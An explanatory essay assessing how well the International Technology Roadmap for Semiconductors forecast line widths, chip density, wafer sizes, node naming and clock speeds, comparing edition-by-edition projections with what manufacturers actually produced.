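# How accurately the semiconductor industry's roadmap (ITRS) forecast progress in chips

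## What did the roadmap forecast, and were its numbers predictions or targets?

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a document in which the chip industry set out how small, dense, fast and cheap its products would become over the next 15 years. It began in 1992 as a US effort, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS), went international in 1998 and ended with an edition dated 2015. Its core was a set of tables that gave year-by-year values for technical quantities such as the width of the finest lines, the number of bits on a memory chip, clock speed, supply voltage and cost per transistor. Each value has a year attached, so anyone can check it against what factories produced. What the comparison proves depends on whether the value was a prediction or a target, and the contributors never quite settled which it was.

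### Transistors, nodes and half-pitch

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the wiring between them. Manufacturers use light to print the circuit pattern onto the silicon, layer by layer, in a process called lithography. The finer the lines they can print, the more transistors fit into a square centimetre and the less each one costs.

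Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. It is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who first wrote about the trend in 1965. Sources differ on the interval. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) gives 18 months in its introduction and "1.5 to 2 years" in its glossary. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps*, a history by two members of the industry consortium SEMATECH, gives a fourfold increase every three years, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. Over a 15-year roadmap, doubling every 18 months multiplies the count by about 1,000, compared with about 180 for doubling every two years.

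The industry measured line width by the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeated pattern. Computer memory chips (DRAM) had the tightest pattern of any product, so the industry named each generation of manufacturing process, or technology node, after their half-pitch, such as the 130-nanometre node and the 90-nanometre node. In 2001 the roadmap's committee defined a node as a shrink to about 0.7 times the previous dimension. This roughly halves the area of the same circuit, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5.

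One node therefore doubles the number of components, and a fourfold increase needs another factor of two from other changes. In the 1992 table, memory goes from 64 megabits per chip in the 1995 column to 256 in the 1998 column. Finer lines (0.35 to 0.25 micrometres) account for a factor of about 2 and a larger chip for 1.6, and a more compact memory cell has to provide the remaining 1.3. So a forecast could be right about line width but wrong about bits per chip.

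### From the SEMATECH workshops to the IRDS

In the mid-1980s, Japanese firms made memory chips at higher yields than their US rivals and sold them for less. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) counts this among the industry's four great crises. SEMATECH, a government-backed consortium of US chip makers, was part of the response. Between June 1987 and March 1988, about 20 planners from its future member companies held workshops on what US manufacturers would need to be competitive again by 1990–93. Spencer and Seidel treat these workshops as the first semiconductor roadmaps.

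The next attempt was more openly a plan to speed up progress. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee and the White House science office brought nearly 100 people to North Carolina for a workshop called Micro Tech 2000. The workshop was meant to find out whether US industry could have a 0.12-micrometre process "ahead of current forecasts", in time for a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000. Its report that August laid out a path that would gain roughly one generation. The industry responded that the technology could probably advance faster but that the economics might not justify it.

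The advisory committee then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, to take over. Moore chaired the association's technology committee, and in November 1992 he led a three-day workshop of about 200 people in Irving, Texas. Eleven working groups brought drafts, debated them in joint and separate sessions, and produced a roadmap extending to 2007. A second edition, extending to 2010, followed in 1994 after a one-day meeting of almost 300 people in Boulder, Colorado.

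Spencer and Seidel reprint the main tables of all three exercises, and the dates for each line width show how far a goal and a trend can lie apart:

| Finest line (micrometres) | Micro Tech 2000 (1991) | 1992 roadmap | 1994 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 0.12–0.13 | 2000 | 2004 | 2004 |
| 0.10 | – | 2007 | 2007 |
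| 0.07 | – | – | 2010 |

The Micro Tech dates answer the question of what a determined push could achieve. Those of 1992 follow the historical trend, and the 1994 group left them alone. (The comparison is a little rough, because Micro Tech aimed at engineering samples and early production, while the 1992 roadmap dated the start of production.)

A third US edition came out in 1997. In April 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The five regions revised the 1997 tables together that year and published the first full international edition in 1999. Major editions then appeared in odd years, with smaller updates in between. By 2012 phones and tablets had changed what chips were for, and the organisers began to rebuild the roadmap around whole systems under the name ITRS 2.0. The association announced the 2015 edition in July 2016, and Circuits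 Assembly's *SIA Releases Final Semiconductor Roadmap* reported that it would be the last. The engineers' society IEEE had already started a successor that May, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page lists a 2025 update.

### How a number got into the tables

The 1994 roadmap started from Moore's law. The coordinating committee assumed that complexity would keep rising fourfold every three years until 2010. Many experts objected that this pace would be extremely hard to sustain, but, as Spencer and Seidel put it, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon", so the committee kept the old trend. It was the only trend that several hundred people could agree on, so its adoption does not show that most of them thought it the most likely outcome.

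The procedure had matured by the 2001 edition. A committee of two to four members from each region first drew up central tables with the main numbers for each year. Twelve international working groups, covering areas such as lithography, design and testing, then wrote their own chapters and detailed tables to match. In all, 839 volunteers took part, more than half of them from chip makers and most of the rest from equipment suppliers and research institutions. The committee and working groups exchanged drafts through three international meetings until the tables agreed.

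The committee deliberately set its headline targets from the top down. It based them partly on the "compelling economic strategy" of keeping up the historical rate of progress, and described the central tables as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the working groups' tendency to become conservative. Specialists were therefore under some pressure not to let the obstacles they saw in their own field slow the schedule.

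The forecasts could be mechanical, as the half-pitch row shows. The ITRS committee took 350 nanometres in 1995 and halved it every second node, which gives 247.5, 175, 123.7, 87.5, 61.9, 43.8, 30.9 and 21.9. Rounded, these are the familiar 250, 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22. The committee only had to judge how many years to put between nodes, and from 2001 it chose three. The table's final entry, "22 nm in 2016", is the last term of that series.

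Other rows depended on this one. A working group could name a headline row as the "driver" of one of its own rows, and if the committee later moved the driver forward by a year, the dependent row moved with it by default. So a table with dozens of rows contains far fewer independent forecasts, and a tally of hits and misses across all the rows would count the same judgement many times.

### What a table entry claimed

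Under the 2001 definition, a technology enters production in the year when a leading manufacturer first ships 10,000 units a month made with production tools, provided that a second company follows within three months. That threshold is low. In a worked example, the ITRS committee put the output of one full-sized factory at about six million chips a month, and 10,000 is less than 0.2 per cent of that. The roadmap's dates were for the most advanced technology, while most of the world's production at any moment used older processes.

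Earlier editions used other events. The columns of the 1994 table give the year of first DRAM shipment, which can come well before volume production. For example, manufacturers demonstrated a one-gigabit memory chip at a conference in 1997, and the 1999 edition's targets were 1999 for first samples and 2003 for production. Comparing a forecast of one event with the date of another can make the roadmap look years early or late.

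Each entry in the detailed tables also had a colour. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were optimising it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to meet the requirement in volume production. The contributors called a row of red cells the "red brick wall" and a single requirement without a solution a "red brick". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), lecture slides by the chair of the 2001 edition's design group, also defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research. In most cases red began within five years, and the wall that the 1999 edition had placed at 2005 looked in 2001 as if it might arrive by 2003.

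Readers tended to ignore the colours and treat every printed number as certain, which the 2001 introduction calls "a serious mistake". It distinguishes two kinds of red cell. For some, the consensus was that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, though no current proposal inspired much confidence. For others, the consensus was that the industry would *never* reach it, because a work-around would make it irrelevant or because progress would stop. Since both kinds were the same colour, a red number that failed to come true may have been a wrong forecast or a value that its compilers did not expect the industry to reach.

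### Extrapolation, requirement or goal

The roadmap's contributors described it as both a prediction and a set of targets, so their wording doesn't settle the question. According to its foreword, the 2001 edition "predicts the main trends" in the industry. A few pages later, it is described as a consensus on the "best current estimate" of research needs, put together "in the spirit of a challenge", with "targets" for suppliers to meet. Kahng told his audience that the roadmap sets requirements for the industry's suppliers, then listed "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions in the process. The summary table in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013) is titled "Technology Trend Targets", while IEEE's *What is the IRDS?* describes the roadmap's successor as "a set of predictions".

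Some rows of the roadmap are easier to classify than the whole. The half-pitch series extrapolates a past trend, so if it fails, the trend has changed. The row for affordable cost per transistor is a requirement. The 2001 committee calculated it by taking the historical trend in selling prices and subtracting a profit margin of about 60 per cent for microprocessors, without using the forecasts of chip size or density. If transistors had turned out more expensive, the calculation would still have been a fair account of what the market needed. The long-term columns, with one node every three years down to 22 nanometres, are goals. The 2001 text presents them to readers as a "challenge", and missing them may reflect a lack of money or effort as much as a lack of foresight.

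Firms also treated the central tables as a schedule to beat, which the ITRS committee admitted quickly made many of its numbers obsolete. Spencer and Seidel had already said that roadmaps in general "are out of date and, by definition, incorrect" as soon as people write them.

The roadmap's dates, at least, can be tested, even though a defender can always excuse a missed forecast by calling it a target. The notes to the 2001 tables describe the dates as current best estimates of the timing of introduction, and they define the event being timed. A comparison is valid only if the forecast and the actual date refer to the same event. Where the definition changed between editions, a difference of one year means little, but a difference of several years is still informative.

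Rates of change are a second thing to test, and they are less sensitive to definitions, because a constant lag between first shipment and volume production drops out. If a node takes *T* years, the half-pitch changes each year by

0.5^(1/(2*T*)) − 1

which is −10.9 per cent for a three-year cycle and −15.9 per cent for a two-year one. The gap looks small but compounds. Starting from 130 nanometres in 2001, a three-year cycle leads to about 23 nanometres after 15 years and a two-year cycle to just under 10.

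The revisions from one edition to the next provide a third test, which works whether the numbers were predictions or targets. If a committee's estimates are unbiased, new information should move them earlier about as often as later. A long run of changes in one direction means that the committee kept making the same mistake or holding to the same hope. Up to 2001, the node dates repeatedly moved earlier, while the clock speeds later moved in the opposite direction. Contributors had noticed that the node dates kept moving earlier. When Kahng presented the forecast that memory half-pitch would return to a three-year cycle after 2001, he added "but….so we have said before" on the same slide.

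## How well did it forecast the size and density of chips, and why did node names stop being measurements?

### Node dates before and after 2001

The 1994 roadmap predicted line widths of 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13 micrometres for 1998, 2001 and 2004. According to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), the industry reached them in 1997, 1999 and 2001, one, two and three years early. The errors are probably larger, because the 1994 roadmap's dates in Spencer and Seidel's table are for first DRAM shipments, while the 2001 edition's dates are for volume production.

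All three generations arrived early because the 1994 group allowed three years per node and the industry took two. Both series start from 0.35 micrometres in 1995, so the error grows by a year with each generation. The group expected an annual shrink of 10.9 per cent, but the industry achieved 15.9 per cent.

The Micro Tech 2000 dates were the closest, even though they were meant to be ambitious. The industry reached these three line widths only about a year after those dates, and the real gap was smaller because the dates were for samples and early production. In hindsight, the 1992 and 1994 groups made the forecast worse by returning to the historical trend.

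By 2001 the industry had completed three two-year cycles in a row, but the committee again projected three-year cycles, through 2016. It knew this might be wrong, and it put off considering a further one-year advance or a two-year long-term trend until the 2002 update. For memory chips, the three-year forecast was nearly right. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Executive Summary* (2011) gives a DRAM half-pitch of 36 nanometres for 2011. The 2001 schedule implies about 40, and a two-year cycle would have led to 23. The fall from 130 to 36 nanometres in ten years means a node cycle of about 2.7 years, so the forecast was only about a year off after a decade.

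The same edition was less accurate on processors and erred in the opposite direction. The committee expected the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off, to be 25 nanometres long in 2007. The 2011 edition lists it at 24 nanometres in 2011, four years late. The half-pitch of a processor's finest metal wiring was also late, by about two years, judging by the value the 2013 edition reset it to. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* (Chan, Kahng and colleagues, 2014) describes that reset.

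| Dimension in 2013 (nanometres) | 2001 edition | 2011 edition | 2013 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch | 32 | 28 | – |
| Processor metal half-pitch | 32 | 27 | 40 |
| Processor gate length | 13 | 20 | – |

The middle row contains an error about the current year, which is more embarrassing than any of the 15-year errors. In 2011 the committee put the metal half-pitch at 38 nanometres for that year and 27 for 2013. In 2013 it revised the 2013 figure to 40, which is coarser than its figure for 2011. The starting value must have been wrong, probably because of where the data came from. Chan and colleagues write that earlier models of chip layout relied on data sheets, white papers and photographs of chips, which lacked the actual spacing of the wires. For the 2013 edition, Chipworks, a firm that takes chips apart and measures them, gave the roadmap's contributors access to its reports.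 Some of the roadmap's figures for the present were therefore estimates too, and the good score for DRAM deserves a little caution because it relies on the ITRS's own numbers.

### Bits, gates and chip area

The 1992 table also made forecasts for whole products. For 2007 it has logic chips with 20 million gates (a gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation) and an area of 1,250 square millimetres, 16-gigabit memory chips, and silicon wafers 200 to 400 millimetres across. The column for 2001 is easier to score, because the 2001 edition describes the same year. (The committee filled in part of that description from a model of a typical chip, so it is close to a record of products without quite being one.)

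| | Forecast for 2001 | ITRS figure for 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per DRAM chip in production | 1 gigabit | 0.5 gigabit |
| DRAM chip area | 500 mm² | 127 mm² |
| Gates per logic chip | 5 million | about 12 million |
| Logic chip area | 800 mm² | 140 mm² (desktop), 310 mm² (server) |
| Logic transistors per cm² (1994 forecast) | 13 million | 39 million |

The gate count in the last column comes from the committee's model server processor, which had 50 million logic transistors in 2001, with every four transistors counted as one gate.

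The memory chip held half the forecast number of bits on a quarter of the forecast area, so its density was twice what the 1992 group had expected. Finer lines account for nearly all of the difference, since (0.18/0.13)² is about 1.9. The group was about right on how tightly memory cells would pack at a given line width, but it misjudged when the finer lines would arrive and how large the chip would be.

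Chip size was the worst miss of the three. The 1992 group assumed that chips would keep growing, but cost and power led manufacturers to hold the area flat. A logic chip of 1,250 square millimetres would have been too large for the lithography tools of 2001, which could expose 800 square millimetres at once, and the committee then expected the affordable field to shrink to 572. The model server processor in the 2013 edition measures 260 square millimetres.

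The committee also revised its forecast of a 16-gigabit memory chip for 2007. By 2001 it expected 4-gigabit chips to be in production in 2007, with 16-gigabit chips only at the stage of first introduction. It had lowered its forecast of growth in bits per chip from a doubling every 18 months to one every two years, and slower still towards the end of the period. Its model implied about 50 million gates for a 2007 server processor, well above the 20 million forecast in 1992. The 1992 table therefore put memory capacity too high and the number of logic gates too low, and an average over its rows would hide both errors.

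### Wafers and insulators

A forecast range of 200 to 400 millimetres for wafer diameter is too wide to test. In 1994 the group settled on 300 millimetres for the 0.18- and 0.13-micrometre generations, and dated the first of these to 2001. That forecast was clearly right, because manufacturers began to build up 300-millimetre capacity that year.

The roadmap was clearly wrong about when the industry would move to the next wafer size, 450 millimetres. A wafer that size has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one and yields correspondingly more chips each time it goes through the factory. The 2001 committee expected the industry to need the first 450-millimetre manufacturing in 2013 and put that size in the table for high-volume production, but warned that nobody knew whether the usual way of growing silicon crystals would work economically at this diameter. The 2011 edition still treated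 the change as a special topic. By 2014, a trade-press headline cited by Chan and colleagues reported that work on the larger wafers had halted.

The roadmap had trouble for longer with low-*k* insulators, which separate the wires on a chip. A lower dielectric constant, *k*, means that neighbouring wires interfere less and signals travel faster. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a *k* of about 4. In 2001 the committee expected chip makers to adopt materials with progressively lower values, between about 2 and 3. In the 2013 edition the wiring specialists reported no tangible progress since 2009 and no solution below 2. Progress was difficult because insulators with a lower *k* tend to be porous and weak. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2015 Edition More Moore* (2015) reports that the pores trap moisture and process chemicals, and that the layers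 conduct heat poorly and stand up less well to testing and packaging.

The harshest criticism appears to be an unsigned reader's comment on Semiconductor Digest's report of the 2013 edition. The writer, who had worked on two of the candidate materials, calls the projections "completely unrealistic for the past 15 years" and guesses that the industry wasted more than a billion dollars on them. The writer is not neutral and gives no basis for the sum. But the comment also complains that contributors kept revising a target that materials chemists already thought hopeless by 1999, which fits the lack of progress the contributors themselves later reported.

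### The density shortfall

Each node should double the number of transistors per square millimetre. In the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition System Drivers Abstract* (2013), the design specialists reported that density in actual products had increased only 1.6-fold per node since 2007, even though lithography had kept pace. Over the three two-year nodes from 2007 to 2013, density therefore rose about fourfold instead of eightfold. Chan and colleagues date the start of the gap to 2008.

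To find the source of the lost density, they express the area of a circuit as *A* × *F*², where *F* is the metal half-pitch and *A* is a constant that depends on the layout. Chipworks' measurements gave an *A* of about 60 for a cell of on-chip memory (SRAM) in every generation from 65 to 20 nanometres. For a simple logic gate, *A* fell gradually to 155. The basic building blocks were therefore shrinking at least as fast as *F*², so most of the loss must come from the space around them and from how designers used them.

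The 2013 abstract names several causes. Narrower wires wear out sooner, so designers space them farther apart and choose larger versions of the standard cells. Transistors vary more from one to the next, and chips have to work across a range of temperatures and voltages. Engineers check a design against pessimistic assumptions before they release it, and each assumption adds some area. Chip architecture also contributes, because by 2013 graphics units, memory controllers and other parts outside the processor cores took up around 30 per cent of a processor.

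In their model for later years, Chan and colleagues let the design margins grow by a factor of 1.12 per node and the area outside the cores by another 1.12. Together these reproduce the shortfall, since 2/(1.12 × 1.12) is about 1.6. The even split is a modelling choice, because they had no transistor counts for the parts outside the cores and had to treat them as overhead.

The claim that lithography had kept pace also sits awkwardly with the reset of the metal half-pitch from 27 to 40 nanometres in the same edition. Some of the missing density may simply reflect wires that were coarser than the roadmap assumed. (The abstract does include lithography in its list of causes, with a rueful "and, yes".)

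The committee then expected the metal pitch to shrink more slowly as well, on a three-year cycle for the next two nodes. With transistor counts still rising by a factor of 1.6 per node, chips would have had to grow. To avoid this, the contributors added a factor for better design, which shrinks the logic area by 7 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and so recovers one full node. They called this projection optimistic, and it's hard to see it as a forecast, because they worked out how much improvement the old trend needed and wrote it into the table. In 2015 the ITRS still called for an area reduction of more than 50 per cent per node, every two to three years.

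Line width no longer indicated density in flash memory, which keeps its data without power. In 2013 manufacturers began to stack the cells in many layers with a *larger* spacing than before, which the 2011 edition had not forecast. The ITRS then listed a 2013 half-pitch of 18 nanometres for flat flash chips and 64 for stacked ones. Either approach would let capacity double every two years.

### How the node name came loose

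For a long time, one number could describe a process because a transistor's gate length was about the same as the half-pitch. From the mid-1990s, processor makers shortened gates faster than they shrank other features, because a shorter gate makes a faster transistor. The name of the 130-nanometre node of 2001 was still a measurement, but only of the DRAM half-pitch. The processor half-pitch was 150 nanometres, and manufacturers printed processor gates at 90 nanometres and then etched them down to 65.

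Companies also began to announce "node acceleration", often without defining their criteria, as the ITRS complained in 2011. Its committee had already given up on a single number. From 2007 it asked for only the year of production as the standard heading of its tables, and it stopped using the term "technology node", hoping to avoid adding to the confusion.

Chip makers kept the names anyway. Each generation was supposed to shrink to 0.7 times the last, so the number in the name fell by that factor regardless of the actual dimensions. WikiChip, a reference site on chips, calls the names "effectively a self-fulfilling prophecy driven by Moore's Law". According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, after around the 22 and 28-nanometre generation the number no longer corresponds to any structure on the chip. Names don't match between companies either. Intel's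 "10 nm" is closer in density to the "7 nm" of its rivals TSMC and Samsung. The ITRS committee brought back node labels in its 2013 edition, running down to below 2 nanometres, but they matched neither the gate length nor the half-pitch.

Intel 4 shows how far node names now are from actual dimensions. Intel's conference paper, *Intel 4 CMOS Technology Featuring Advanced FinFET Transistors optimized for High Density*, gives a gate pitch (the distance from one transistor gate to the next) of 50 nanometres and a minimum metal pitch of 30. Even the metal half-pitch is 15 nanometres, almost four times the number in the name. The IEEE's roadmap projects a gate pitch of 45 nanometres and a metal pitch of 20 for a "2.1 nm" label, according to the encyclopedia article *2 nm process*.

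Node names still indicate something about density. AnandTech's *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail* compares the process with its predecessor, Intel 7. The gate pitch shrank to 0.83 times its Intel 7 value and the metal pitch to 0.75, which together would have cut the cell area to about 0.62. Intel also redesigned its standard cells to be about 8 metal pitches tall instead of 10, which brought the area down to 0.49. Density therefore about doubled, at least for this kind of cell. On a logarithmic scale, more than a third of that gain came from the new layout and the rest from finer lines.

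### Replacing the label, and scoring by it

One remedy is to publish the dimensions that determine density. Brian Cline, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that gate pitch times metal pitch gives a good estimate of the smallest possible area of a transistor. Paolo Gargini, the chairman of the IRDS, has proposed a label made of these two pitches and the number of layers of transistors on the chip. The product of the two pitches is 1,500 square nanometres for Intel 4 and 900 for the projected "2.1 nm" process, a gain in density of about 1.7 times. If the two names were lengths, the gain would be 3.6 times. The product still leaves out cell height, which mattered a lot for Intel 4, so a count of transistors per square millimetre in a standard mix of circuits would be fairer, though the industry would have to agree on the mix.

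The drift in node names matters because it can make a missed forecast look like a hit. In 2001 the committee forecast a half-pitch of 32 nanometres for 2013, for both memory and processors. Around 2013, foundries, the firms that make chips to other companies' designs, were bringing in processes called "20 nm". Judged by those names, the industry had beaten the forecast by more than a full node. But the 2013 edition gave the processor half-pitch as 40 nanometres, so the forecast had been too optimistic. Judging by name can only make the forecasts look better than they were, because the names kept shrinking on schedule while the dimensions fell behind. Claims that the industry stayed on the roadmap after about 2007 therefore need a pitch or density figure to support them.

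### Has the IRDS done better?

The IRDS lists pitches next to its labels, which makes its forecasts easier to check than if it gave only names. Its record is too short to show that it forecasts better than the ITRS did. A small error in nanometres would not prove much, because gate pitch now changes slowly, by only a tenth between Intel 4 and the projected "2.1 nm" process. A forecast could be years off on the date and still be close on the pitch, so dates and area per transistor are harder tests.

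The lithography chapter of the IRDS (2023) projects that chip area per device will shrink faster than the critical dimensions. This reverses the pattern of 2007 to 2013, when density fell short of what the line widths allowed. The Intel 4 figures fit the new projection, but Intel had published them the year before, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction.

The projection may also hold for only part of a chip. In *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, an analysis for the chip-measurement firm TechInsights, Fukuzaki finds that logic cells have kept shrinking because designers use fewer fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current. Designers can't do this with SRAM cells, which have shrunk more slowly than logic cells since 2018. Much of a processor with a large cache is SRAM, so its overall density can fall well short of a forecast that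 its logic cells meet.

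## Why were the clock-speed forecasts so wrong?

A processor's circuits work in step with a clock, whose speed is measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of cycles per second. The roadmap's forecasts of clock speed missed by far more than its forecasts of line width. In 2001 the ITRS committee expected 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The fastest processors on sale in 2016 ran at about 5 GHz, and by 2025 manufacturers had still not sold one that reached 6.7 GHz. The main reason is heat. Falling voltages had kept the heat from faster clocks manageable, but voltages stopped falling in the early 2000s.

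### Dennard scaling

Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance *C*. The power it uses for switching is roughly proportional to

*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *V* is the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions, and its voltage, by the same factor *k*. The capacitance falls by *k*, and the transistor switches *k* times as fast, so the clock can speed up by *k*. The power per transistor is then (1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k*, or 1/*k*² of what it was. The transistor's area also shrinks to 1/*k*², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. This rule is called Dennard scaling. With *k* = 1.4, which is one technology node, twice as many transistors run 1.4 times as fast and produce no more heat.

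The result changes if the voltage stays fixed:

| | Voltage divided by *k* | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/*k* | 1/*k* |
| Voltage squared | 1/*k*² | 1 |
| Frequency | *k* | *k* |
| Power per transistor | 1/*k*² | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 1/*k*² | 1/*k*² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | *k*² |

At *k* = 1.4, heat per unit of area doubles with every node.

The industry had never followed the rule exactly. According to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005), voltage had historically fallen to 0.85 times its previous value per generation instead of 0.7, while clock speed had doubled instead of rising 1.4 times. With those numbers, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or about 1, so power per transistor stayed roughly level while the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled. Partly because of the extra speed, processors were already getting hotter before the voltage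 stopped falling.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage also have to lower the threshold to keep the same speed. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts they take off the threshold. That voltage step depends on temperature and doesn't get smaller as transistors shrink, an exception to scaling that Dennard and his colleagues had pointed out in their 1974 paper.

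In the device forecasts that Kahng presented in 2002, the threshold voltage of a fast processor transistor fell from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007 and 0.003 in 2013. Leakage would rise a hundredfold by 2007 and a thousandfold by 2016. The layer that insulates the gate was also becoming so thin that electrons could tunnel through it. In his slides, Kahng warned of a serious problem, "especially for 2007 and beyond", with static power, which is the power a chip uses even when its transistors aren't switching.

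Chip makers could not accept that much leakage, so they kept the threshold voltage high, which kept the supply voltage high too. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) forecast that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) listed 1.1 volts for 2007, the same as six years earlier, and forecast 0.8 volts for 2016 and 0.65 for 2022. Because switching power depends on the square of the voltage, a chip uses about 2.5 times as much switching power at 1.1 volts as at 0.7.

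### The forecast, edition by edition

Clock speed depends on how fast the transistors are and how much work designers fit into each cycle. Engineers measure the length of a cycle in FO4 delays. One FO4 delay is the time an inverter (the simplest logic gate) takes to drive four copies of itself. Processors handle instructions in a pipeline, which is like an assembly line where each stage takes one cycle. Designers can raise the clock speed by dividing the work into more, shorter stages, even if the transistors are no faster.

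Through 2000 the roadmap's model had clock speed doubling every generation, according to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009). Faster transistors had historically supplied a factor of 1.4 and shorter stages another 1.4. A typical cycle went from 32 FO4 delays at the 180-nanometre node to between 24 and 26 at 130. (That summary may be too neat. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) gives the 1999 edition's figures as 2.1 GHz for 2001 and 2.5 GHz for 2002, an increase of only 19 per cent.)

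In 2001 the committee concluded that the stages could not keep getting shorter. Circuits can't generate a clean clock pulse with a period below about 6 to 8 FO4 delays, and every extra stage needs circuitry to hold its results, which takes 1 to 3 more FO4 delays. Once designers reached that limit, clocks would speed up only as fast as transistors did, by about 17 per cent a year.

In the table, however, clock speed rises by 32 per cent a year from 2001 to 2005 and only then slows to 17 per cent. Kahng's device figures explain the difference. His slides give the basic switching delay of a transistor as 1.63 picoseconds in 2001 and 0.86 in 2005, and one FO4 delay is about 14 times as long. A clock cycle of 26 FO4 delays in 2001 therefore gives 1.7 GHz, and a cycle of 16 in 2005 gives 5.2 GHz, both of which match the table. So the committee had announced that stages would stop getting shorter,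 but its forecast still assumed four more years of shortening.

*The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013) puts the limit that processors were reaching in 2001 at 12 FO4 delays per clock cycle. But the ITRS wrote in 2005 that its figure of 12 replaced a projection of 16 in the 2001 edition, and the arithmetic is consistent with the 2005 account. The change made the forecast more optimistic, because at a given transistor speed, a clock with a cycle of 12 FO4 delays runs a third faster than one with a cycle of 16. The ITRS made this change even though Intel's Pentium 4 had topped out at 3.8 GHz in 2004.

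The committee made the large correction in 2007, when it reset the starting point to 4.7 GHz and cut growth to about 8 per cent a year, or 1.25 times per three-year generation. It explained in a footnote that clock speeds had recently slowed and that designers would have to trade speed against power to stay within an affordable 200 watts per chip. The committee cut growth again in the 2011 edition, to 4 per cent a year, although the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) still has the old wording of "at most" 1.25 times per generation. The ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) keeps the 4 per cent rate, from a base of 5.5 GHz.

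These rates may look like modest adjustments, but they compound over the roadmap's 15 years. Starting from 4.7 GHz in 2007, they lead to very different speeds in 2022:

| Growth per year | Clock speed after 15 years |
|---|---|
| 41% (doubling every two years) | about 810 GHz |
| 17.2% | 51 GHz |
| 8% | 15 GHz |
| 4% | 8.5 GHz |

### The score

The next table compares the clock speeds forecast in three editions of the roadmap with those of some of the fastest processors on sale. All values are in GHz. The 2013 edition's values after its first year are calculated from its 4 per cent growth rate.

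| Year | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | 2013 edition | Fast processor on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | – | – | 2.0 (Intel Pentium 4) |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 | – | 4.7 (IBM POWER6) |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 (IBM zEC12) |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 (IBM z13) |
| 2022 | – | 14.3 | 7.8 | 5.8 (Intel Core i9-13900K) |
| 2025 | – | – | 8.8 | 5.7 (AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D) |

The comparison understates the roadmap's error. The IBM chips went into expensive servers and mainframes, and ran faster than Intel's Xeon and AMD's Opteron, which Kahng names as typical of the server processors in the model. The desktop speeds for 2022 and 2025 are short peaks that only some of a chip's cores reach. Intel sold a desktop chip with a 6.2 GHz peak in 2024, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

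After 15 years, the 2001 edition's forecast was almost six times the actual clock speed, and the 2007 edition's was about 2.5 times. The 2013 edition's forecast was about 50 per cent too high after 12 years. Each revision lowered the forecast, but not by enough. Actual speeds rose from 4.7 GHz in 2007 to 5.7 GHz in 2025, or about 1 per cent a year, so a forecast of no growth would have been more accurate than any the committee published after 2001.

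One scenario from the roadmap's own discussions came close for 2011, though partly by luck. Kahng's slides include a line from the 2000 update for progress "without innovation", meaning that only smaller transistors would raise the speed. The line rises from 0.6 GHz in 1999 to 1.7 GHz in 2005 and 3.4 GHz in 2011. The 2011 value is reasonable for an ordinary desktop processor, but the 2005 value was far too low. Designers first shortened the pipeline stages more than expected in the scenario, and later transistor speed helped the clock less than expected.

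### Did the committee see it coming?

Sebastian Nickel looked into this when he began reviewing the roadmap's editions for Luke Muehlhauser's work on forecasting. He found that people in the industry had known about the physical limits long before they became critical, but were much less certain whether engineers would find a way around them. He was puzzled that the forecasts of clock speed and voltage stayed so optimistic until 2005 and then dropped sharply in 2007. By his reading, the 2001 edition listed three reasons why clock speed could not keep doubling, the 2003 and 2005 editions listed four, and maximum power was first listed in 2007.

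However, the roadmap's list of reasons included heat by 2005. The third of the four reasons in that year's edition is that "thermal envelopes imposed by affordable packaging discourage very deep pipelining". From 2007 the committee attributed all four to the 2001 edition, but Nickel counted only three there, so at least one was probably added later.

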